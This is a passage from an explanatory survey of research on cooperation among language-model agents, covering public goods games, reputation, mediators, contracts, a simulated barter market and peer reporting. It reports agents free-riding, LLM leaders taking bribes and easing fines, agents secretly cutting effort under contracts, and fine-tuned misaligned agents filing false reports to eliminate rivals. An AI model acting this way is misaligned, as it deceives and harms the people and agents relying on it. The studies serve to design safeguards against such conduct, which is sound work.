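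The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal. Agents could not talk to one another, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could earn a reputation or take revenge on a particular agent in a later round. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

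| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and co-authors) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
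| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the sanctioning group, and some explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. Rewording the game as a community project reduced their free-riding but did not end it.

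The paper's title still overstates what the table shows. All the reasoning models came from one developer, OpenAI, and two of the five rows rest on a single run. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with each increase in reasoning effort, when it should have fallen if reasoning itself corrupted the models. The group was also more divided at the highest setting, with most agents contributing heavily and nearly a third contributing almost nothing.

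The more important finding for deterrence is that the successful groups hardly punished anyone. GPT-4o agents used rewards almost exclusively, and the Llama agents gave out about 17 rewards for each punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cut the damage from a punishment token from 3 to 1 and, in a separate test, raised its cost from 1 to 3. The Llama agents still contributed between 18 and 19 tokens in both cases. Their contributions evidently did not depend on fear of punishment, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an agent that did need deterring joined them. The agents that relied most on punishment, o3-mini at high effort, earned an average of 37 a round. They would have earned 40 if they had all contributed nothing and neither punished nor rewarded one another.

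These experiments were run between January and March 2025, and all the models are now several generations old. More recent punishment experiments have changed the design as well as the models, and the ones below leave out the choice between institutions, so they don't show whether current reasoning models would still free-ride in the original game.

### When the option to punish makes things worse

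An earlier experiment had found that letting agents punish each other could help one model and harm another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice as much. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how generous its partner had recently been to others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This was repeated for ten generations. In one version, donors could also give up any amount of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's.

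When agents could punish one another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer on average, GPT-4o groups changed little, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups became much poorer. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. The Claude agents punished too rarely for the punishments themselves to explain much of their gain. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but the five runs varied so widely that the gain could also be due to chance. These models date from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

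Experiments from 2026 show similar harm in other models. Teo gave the public goods game to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The option to punish reduced the final contribution at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In humans, it had raised the average by about 12. In three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors. The wording used for the punishment, such as "fee" or "deduction", did not explain why it was misdirected.

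*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of small open-weight models. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. This is a correlation among 11 models, so it does not prove that heavier punishment caused the larger falls.

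The models may have differed from people partly because they free-rode less to begin with. Human contributions collapse without punishment, so punishment can raise them a great deal. Most of the models in Bin Tareaf's study ended the ordinary game contributing at least as much as they had at the start, and several contributed nearly everything. Punishment in such a group is likely to hit an agent that was already cooperating. The models were also small, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports another public goods experiment, in which agents responded to punishment much as people do. Agents used punishment in every run, final contributions were always higher with it than without it, and after the first punishments the group kept contributing without needing more.

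Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, studied cheating in a simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, told to care only about their own utility, bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds and could cheat by taking a delivery without sending their own. The experimenters also added three waves of agents programmed to cheat. In one version of the market, agents could anonymously punish anyone, losing 1 themselves to make the target lose 3. That version came last of the eight tested. Honest agents earned a total of 685 each in it, compared with 1,209 in the version where they could only talk.

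Ng and Shen blame second-order free riders, since each agent left punishing to the others, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market should have performed about as well as the one with communication alone. Instead, it was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, at 189 against 318, before any programmed cheats arrived. Honest agents may have punished one another, or the option to punish may have made them warier of trading. Part of the gap could also be luck, since each version was run only once.

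### Conditions for punishment among AI agents

Peer punishment is most likely to work in small groups that stay together. In the seven-agent game, an agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains about 15.4 compared with contributing them. Spending 6 tokens to punish it removes 18 of its tokens, which turns free-riding into a loss. If one such punishment persuades the free rider to contribute everything from then on, every other member receives about 4.6 more per round, and an agent that spent the full 6 by itself is ahead after two rounds. In a group of 70 under the same rules, the punisher would have to spend 7 and would get back less than 0.5 per round, so it would still be behind after all 15 rounds.

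Each member of the small group would still prefer that somebody else do the punishing, but one willing punisher is enough. Developers might therefore do better to train or instruct some agents to punish than to hope that agents will volunteer out of self-interest. This works only if the punishers can tell who broke the rule and the violator cares about what it loses. The Qwen results suggest that an agent that misidentifies violators is worse than one that never punishes, because it lowers the payoff from cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, warn of punishment cascades and argue that agents need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

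Peer punishment's most important weakness for safety is that every member can punish the others. If the rules let an agent spend all 20 of its second-stage tokens on punishment, one hostile member of the seven can make the others lose 60 tokens in a single round. That is most of the 84 tokens a round that the whole group gains when everyone cooperates instead of free-riding. The labels change every round, so the victims cannot single out the attacker in the next one. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, giving everyone the power to punish can make a group less immune to a member with unknown aims, even while it deters selfish members.

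A cap of 2 punishment tokens per agent would limit the hostile member's damage to 6. But at least three honest agents would then have to spend tokens before free-riding became a loss, which brings back the second-order dilemma. A group could instead leave punishment to a central body, though that body would have to handle false reports. It could also use a mediator that makes some defections impossible, so that no one would have to punish them.

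## Reputation, mediators and contracts among self-interested models

Under peer punishment, an agent still gains by defecting, and others must penalise it afterwards. A platform designer can instead change the interaction so that a selfish agent does better by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of doing this: repeating the game, showing agents each other's records, offering a mediator and letting agents sign contracts.

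The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The models played every possible match-up three times and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and left out the names of the games, which made it harder for the models to recall textbook answers.

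One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. In the public goods game, three players each contributed one unit or nothing to a pot that the program multiplied by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the seller with the lower price got that price plus 2 and the other got that price minus 2, so each wanted to undercut the other until both charged 2. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with a second player, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

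### How the mechanisms remove the gain from defecting

Under repetition, the same agents play again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. That probability is above the 1/2 needed for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, agents get new partners every round and see how each partner behaved in its recent games with others. A fuller version also shows how those others behaved in their own earlier games, and so on.

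Mediation has more steps. Each agent proposes a rule for the mediator, all the agents vote, and the program announces the winning rule. Each agent then either delegates its move to the mediator or acts for itself. Suppose the winning rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and otherwise to defect on behalf of the one that did. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes (A's payoff first):

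| | B delegates | B cooperates by itself | B defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates by itself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects by itself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. A can no longer get 3 by defecting on B, because the mediator cooperates for B only if A has delegated too. If B acts for itself, A gets the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and an agent that delegates gets at least 1.

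Agents also propose and vote on contracts, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Suppose it requires an agent that defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now better whatever B does, as it would be with any payment above 1. A payment of 2 also compensates the victim in full, so once both have signed, A gets 2 by cooperating even if B is hostile and doesn't mind paying, provided that B can pay.

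Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support any outcome that gives every player more than an equilibrium of the original game does. With a mediator or a contract, the players can reach these higher payoffs in an equilibrium whose threats are all credible. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. For the simpler version of reputation, they prove only that the players can reach them in a Nash equilibrium, whose threats may not be credible.

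Like the folk theorem, this theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If B is going to defect rather than delegate, A gains nothing by delegating, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium with the mediator in place. The same is true of a contract that each agent expects the other to reject. The theorem also does not distinguish good cooperation from collusion, a risk that Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. The mediator and the contract above could stabilise a cartel, just as retaliation can.

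In larger groups, a single hostile agent can also end cooperation for the whole group by refusing to delegate, because the mediator in the proof cooperates only if everyone delegates. In the public goods game, that would cut the other two players' payoffs from 1.5 to 1. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, universal delegation is not 1-immune.

### What the models did

The table puts the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

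| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
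| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning alone therefore cannot explain why newer models free-ride.

The overall ranking depends on the choice of games. Repetition did best in the trust game and came close to contracts in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts lead mainly because of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where repetition did poorly. Mediation was weakest in the public goods game, the only game with three players, as one would expect if one player's refusal can spoil a deal.

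Contracts also transfer points between agents, sometimes unfairly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs, but they show that one member can do badly even when the group total is high. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

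The last column shows results from a simulated market in which users switch to the models that earn the most, so a model's share of the population grew over 1,000 steps if it outperformed the others. Without a mechanism, competition drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated with any regularity. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost universal, and the models driven out were those that used the mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

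This is encouraging for a market of selfish agents, but selection helps only if agents that earn little disappear. An operator that deploys an agent to do harm has no reason to withdraw it when it earns little. The population also contained only six general-purpose models, none trained to exploit the mechanisms.

### Why reputation did badly

In theory, reputation can work through a rule called standing. Every agent starts with a good label and loses it by defecting when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones, which punishes the bad partners without hurting the punisher's reputation. But applying the rule requires knowing whether the agents a partner defected on in the past were bad themselves, so the proof needs the fuller version.

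The models did worse with this extra information than without it. In both versions they usually punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent had little reason to build a good record. Apart from the two Gemini models, they also free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many of them began with a bad record.

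The models do not seem to have weighed future payoffs correctly either. In theory, cooperation should increase when another round is more likely. But in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler version of reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can work out what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. A reputation system gives the model a history to interpret but doesn't show how others will interpret it. Consistent with this, 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about other players. Tewolde also notes that the agents had no way to agree on a shared norm for judging records, and that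 CoopEval tested particular reputation systems, not every possible one. A platform that published the labels "good" and "bad" itself might do much better, although agents would then have to trust the platform.

### A market with hostile traders

Ng and Shen's barter simulation, in which anonymous punishment came last, tests similar mechanisms in a setting closer to a real market. Each of its 18 agents can make only one of three goods. A unit costs 1 to produce, and an agent gains 3 from each unit it consumes of a good it cannot make, so an honest one-for-one swap earns each side 2. An agent that cheats gets the other side's unit and keeps its own to trade again, while the victim loses the 1 it spent on production.

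Each round, stocks shrink by a fifth and are rounded down, so a single leftover unit disappears and agents have to keep trading. Each agent can deal with only seven to nine neighbours, remembers how they have treated it, and can send private messages or warn the whole market. The version with no formal mechanism therefore already had repeated dealings and gossip, which helps explain why trade did not collapse as cooperation did in CoopEval's one-off games.

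Four programmed cheats joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing their number to 16 of the 34 traders. The table gives the average utility of an honest agent.

| Added to messages | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software completes a trade that both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of neighbours | Agents drop links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
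| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends suspicious agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | A public score tracks each agent's trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Filing a complaint costs 1; a convicted cheat pays 5 and the victim receives 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
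| Anonymous punishment | An agent gives up 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation led from the start, but most of its advantage over messages alone came after the cheats arrived. The gap was 41 in the first 50 rounds and 124 in the last 50. Mediation prevents cheating rather than deterring it, because neither side can cheat if both delegate the trade. It also works on one trade at a time, so a hostile agent that refuses to delegate spoils only its own trades. In a three-player public goods game, such an agent can spoil the outcome for everyone.

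Agents delegated 57.8% of trades to a mediator. Ng and Shen report that no agent cheated in the rest, and suggest that the option of mediation itself deterred cheating. But the agents programmed to cheat always did so when they could, so either honest agents never traded with them directly or the no-cheating result excludes those trades.

The reputation score was slow to expose a newcomer that cheated every time. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and after each trade the new score was 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the trade had succeeded. An agent that cheated in its first six trades therefore still had a score of 0.53. Agents could also see raw trade counts, so they did not have to rely on the score.

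Contracts came first in CoopEval, but here they did worse than having no mechanism. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and they broke 21.3% of those that fell due. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to the extra steps and the fear of penalties. CoopEval's agents voted once on a contract for a single game, while these agents had to draft, review and sign a contract for each deal. Agents that would have traded fairly anyway gained little from this effort. Lower trading volume cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with messages alone completed more trades (12,563) than agents with mediation (8,330) but earned less.

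Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language-model attackers and refined their instructions through six versions. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, from 1,556 with the programmed cheats to 1,350, but the market did not collapse.

The result is promising but weaker than Ng and Shen's phrase "bent but not broken" suggests. They ran each version only once, and the first attack raised honest agents' utility by 14.0%, perhaps because the attackers added useful trade. Much of the 13.3% fall could therefore be due to chance. They count a mechanism as robust if honest agents' utility stays above zero under attack, but every mechanism in the table, including anonymous punishment, met that standard against the programmed cheats. They also propose comparing the result with a market that faces the same attack without any mechanism, but they don't report such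 a run.

### An enforcer that takes payments

CoopEval and the barter market both assume an enforcer that always follows its rule. The mediator is part of the simulation's code, and no agent can bribe or rewrite it. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) made the enforcer a language model that had something to gain. In each of 4,320 public goods games, five agents played 15 rounds and each received 10 points per round. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, members could also offer the leader points with a private note. The leader could accept the points and still fine the member.

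GPT-5.6 Luna leaders told only to maximise their own payoff fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if the free rider had offered no bribe and 1.8 if it had. Even leaders told to put the group's earnings first reduced the fine from 2.3 to 0.7 when offered a bribe. Suppose each point in the pot returns 0.5 to every player, one of the three rates in the experiment. A member then gains 5 points by keeping all 10 of its own, so a fine of 7.7 makes free-riding a loss. If the member pays a bribe of 1 and a fine of 1.8, it is still 2.2 points ahead.

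Members chose whether to pay, so those who paid may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the leniency persisted when the experimenters added a programmed free rider that offered the leader 1 point every round. This one agent reduced the total earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 15% to 19%, depending on the leader's instructions.

Publishing every contribution, offer and fine raised that loss to 20–26%. One likely reason is that the record also showed members when bribery worked. Under self-interested leaders, members that had paid a bribe and escaped a fine kept bribing and contributing nothing 75% of the time without disclosure and 94% with it. Under leaders told to put the group first, disclosure lowered the figure from 83% to 63%. Disclosure informs members but gives them no power to remove or punish the leader.

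In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, by contrast, members rarely offered bribes, and leaders did not go easier on those who did. Allowing payments still reduced group earnings by 11.5% when leaders were self-interested and there was no disclosure, as contributions fell and fines rose. Leaders can therefore do harm by punishing too much, even when bribes don't sway them.

### What a contract cannot check

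An enforcer that runs fixed code is much harder to bribe than a language model, but it can act only on what it can check. This was enough in the barter market, where it could check whether goods had arrived. When agents write software or do research for one another, quality also matters. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, describe two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot distinguish high effort from low effort.

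The following payoffs fit their construction. If there is no contract, both agents defect and get 4 each. With a contract that rules out open defection, the remaining choices are:

| | B makes a high effort | B makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a high effort** | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| **A makes a low effort** | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

The highest total payoff is 32, when both agents make a high effort. But A can then gain 2 by reducing its effort. If it does, B still prefers a high effort, which gives it 13 instead of 12, so the agents can settle into an equilibrium in which only B makes a high effort. No fine or bonus in the contract can prevent this, because the payments depend on whether the agents contributed, not on how hard they worked. As long as both contribute, A's fine or bonus is the same at either level of effort and doesn't affect which one it chooses.

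Huang and colleagues call a set of situations *incontractible* if the contract's terms cannot depend on which one occurs and no single set of actions is best in all of them. Their main theorem is that if every mechanism the designer could choose leaves some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium, selfish agents will on average fall short of the best possible total payoff, whichever mechanism is chosen.

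The proof depends mainly on this assumption, so the results that establish when it holds are more informative. It holds in a strict dilemma, where each agent always does better by defecting, if some defection leaves exactly the same evidence as cooperation. It also holds in a dilemma where the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the designer can impose. It fails if a contract can cover everything that matters or if payments have no limit, so Huang and colleagues restrict their claim to "realistic" mechanisms.

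Economists disagree about how much incomplete contracts matter. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that people who cannot describe future events may still foresee the payoffs and can write the contract in terms of them. Their argument assumes the parties can commit not to renegotiate, which others have questioned.

The theorem also proves only that the shortfall is greater than zero. In the example, the contract raises the total from 8 to 31 out of a possible 32, provided the agents reach one of the better equilibria. Mechanisms can therefore achieve a lot, even though the paper's title may suggest otherwise. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the value lies in things that nobody can verify.

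### Agents that care about the group

Huang and colleagues propose building agents that value the group's welfare. Such an agent maximises u + λW, where u is its own payoff, W is the total for everyone including itself, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. If B makes a high effort, A now compares 16 + 32λ for a high effort with 18 + 31λ for a low one. A makes a high effort if λ is at least 2, which means counting B's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own. No one has to verify A's effort, because A knows how much effort it is making. But the agents need enough information to identify the best outcome.

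The experiments used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. For the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the table gives the percentage of games in which the agents reached the best total.

| What the prompt told the agents to maximise | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
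| The group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts mostly kept to the letter of the agreement but cut their effort. Huang and colleagues supported this explanation by removing the hidden choice of effort, which shrank the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts from 60 percentage points to 16, a remaining gap that could be due to chance. But the percentages exaggerate the loss of welfare, because an outcome worth 31 out of 32 counts as a failure. The near-perfect scores in the bottom row show mainly that models follow an instruction to maximise the group's total. With ordinary prompts (middle row), an unenforced agreement did as well as an enforced one, so much of the contracts' benefit there may have come from discussing a plan.

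Enforced contracts can also be badly written. Huang and colleagues had five agents fish from a shared lake and agree on their own catch limits. The agents often set the limits far too low, and renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient. They caught no more fish in total with enforced contracts than without them.

An agent that cares about the group is easy to exploit. In the software example, a group-minded A paired with a selfish B makes a high effort and gets 13, while B makes little effort and gets 18. B would get 2 less if it became group-minded too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a group collapse. They suggest that agents check one another's code for prosocial instructions before working together. This would show what an agent's prompt tells it to do, but not whether the model follows the prompt.

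A platform also cannot count on outside agents having such values. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' ordinary play and found it close to zero for every model except GPT-4o, the same model that selection drove out of CoopEval's unprotected games. Tewolde argues that we cannot assume every participant in an open market has received the same moral instructions, and that mechanisms are useful because they do not depend on those instructions. Mechanisms and good values are better seen as complements. A contract or mediator protects a group-minded agent from detectable defections, and the agent's own values govern the effort that nobody can check.

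Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, found that a single aligned agent could make unmodified agents more cooperative just by talking to them. If this result holds, a mixed population might need fewer prosocial agents than the software example suggests. But conversation can also spread bad behaviour, as it may have done among OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident.

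## Peer reporting and false accusations

A contract's enforcer can punish only the violations it can check, and no platform can watch every agent all the time. Agents see much of one another's behaviour, so a platform can ask them to report violations and then decide whom to punish. Reporting usually burdens an agent less than punishing does, which eases the second-order dilemma. But it also gives every agent an easy way to hurt competitors. An agent that falsely accuses a rival commits an unsafe defection by getting the institution to punish the rival on its behalf.

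Ye and Steinhardt tested five ways of handling such reports in three simulations where agents compete for rewards.

### The three environments

In the marketing simulation, each agent writes a post promoting a product. A language model plays 64 users, each of whom picks a favourite post or abstains. An agent earns one point each time a user picks its post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things. With 16 agents and no abstentions, the average score is 4 points a round. With only eight agents left, the average rises to 8, whether or not the other eight had broken a rule.

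The chatbot simulation pairs agents at random in each round. Both answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The winner gets a point and moves up a public leaderboard. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.

In the fishery, the agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 a round. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, so 16 agents can sustainably take about 14 each. If all of them take 100, the stock collapses in the second round of fishing and nobody earns anything after that. The rules call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

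Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report any number of others, once each, with a written reason. Half the agents were good. The misaligned half were either the models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code or models given one of the three hostile prompts. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs without mentioning reports, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the strongest told it to file reports for that purpose.

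### False reports that nobody asked for

The fine-tuned misaligned agents filed more false reports than accurate ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations, although nothing in their training data was about reporting. One wrote in its reasoning that its target was a direct competitor and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code rarely filed false reports. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing simulation, increasing the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports.

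Agents in early trials of the chatbot experiment rarely filed reports, so Ye and Steinhardt added an instruction that told them to think about improving their leaderboard position and, in the same sentence, about whether their last opponent deserved a report. This may have given agents the idea of filing false reports. But the good agents read the same instruction and still filed few false reports, and the marketing agents lied without it.

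In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents reported mostly accurately. By the study's own count, violators made up about 55% of agents there and 56% in the chatbot simulation, so a larger share of violators doesn't explain the accuracy. A likelier reason is that agents in the fishery gained most by reporting real violators. They could all see how much the others had caught, and removing the agent that overfished would leave the most fish. In the marketing simulation, an honest rival with a popular post was as tempting a target as a dishonest one. Even in the fishery, however, those with the win-at-all-costs prompt reported so indiscriminately that most of the population of agents was gone within three rounds.

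### Five ways to handle a report

The simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call naive, removes every agent that anyone reports, so a single hostile agent can remove all its rivals in one round. Honest reporting under this mechanism is not even what Abraham and colleagues call 1-immune, meaning that no single agent can harm the others by deviating. In the marketing and chatbot simulations with fine-tuned agents, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

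The obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. In the Checked mechanism, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rules, the reporter's reason and what the accused did in the last three rounds. The platform removes the accused only if this verifier finds a clear violation. But every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report is rejected can try again in the next round without penalty. Suppose the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, independently each time. An innocent agent that a rival reports in all 15 rounds then has a 54% chance of being removed.

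Backfire deters false accusations by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. This makes lying risky, but honest reporters can also be removed because of their own mistakes or the verifier's. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, an agent that files ten of them has a 65% chance of removal. A selfish agent would do better to stay silent unless it expected to gain from the target's removal, which brings back the second-order dilemma.

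RepVote replaces removal of the reporter with a loss of influence. Each agent has a reputation ρ, which depends on how many of its reports the verifier has found valid (v) and false (f):

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

The constants come from a prior of (2, 1), which treats a newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so its reputation starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused, the platform updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed, and the score returns to zero. A newcomer can trigger a check with one report, but an agent with a bad record needs other agents to report the accused too, or has to report it more than once.

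Under RepVote, an agent with one valid and two false reports has a reputation of 3/6, or 0.50. The system's weakness is that valid reports can offset false ones, so an agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep a reputation of about 2/3 indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering.

EscRepVote makes laundering much more expensive by counting each false report more heavily than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

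ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The agent with one valid and two false reports now has a reputation of 3/13, or about 0.23. If every false report counted as 3, it would have 0.30. But under that fixed penalty, the reputation of an agent that lied in half its reports would level off at 0.25, whereas under the escalating rule it keeps falling towards zero. The table gives the number of valid reports an agent needs to hold its reputation at 2/3.

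| False reports | Equal weights (RepVote) | Fixed penalty of 3 | Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports and never lets its score fall below 2/3 can include 100 false reports under equal weights, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under the escalating penalty.

An accuser with a low reputation can still trigger a check, but it takes longer. Suspicion accumulates over rounds, so three reports from an agent with a reputation of 3/13 add up to 0.69, which is enough to trigger one. If the check doesn't confirm the accusation, the accuser's reputation drops again and the next check takes longer to trigger.

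The escalating rule also lowers honest reporters' reputations over time, because their mistakes count against them permanently. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it started, but 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but a market that ran for years would end up discounting its most active honest reporters. Letting old mistakes expire would fix this, but it would also let a patient liar recover.

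### Which mechanism worked where

Ye and Steinhardt score a mechanism by tracking the share of violators and the share of innocent agents it has removed over the rounds. They plot the first share against the second and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. If the two shares grow in constant proportion, the score is the first divided by the second, so a score of 2 means the mechanism removes violators at twice the rate of innocents. A score of 1 is no better than chance. An agent counts as a violator if a separate model, GPT-5-mini, finds that it broke a rule at any point in the run.

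| Environment and type of misaligned agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, abuse explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
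| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, abuse explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, abuse explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

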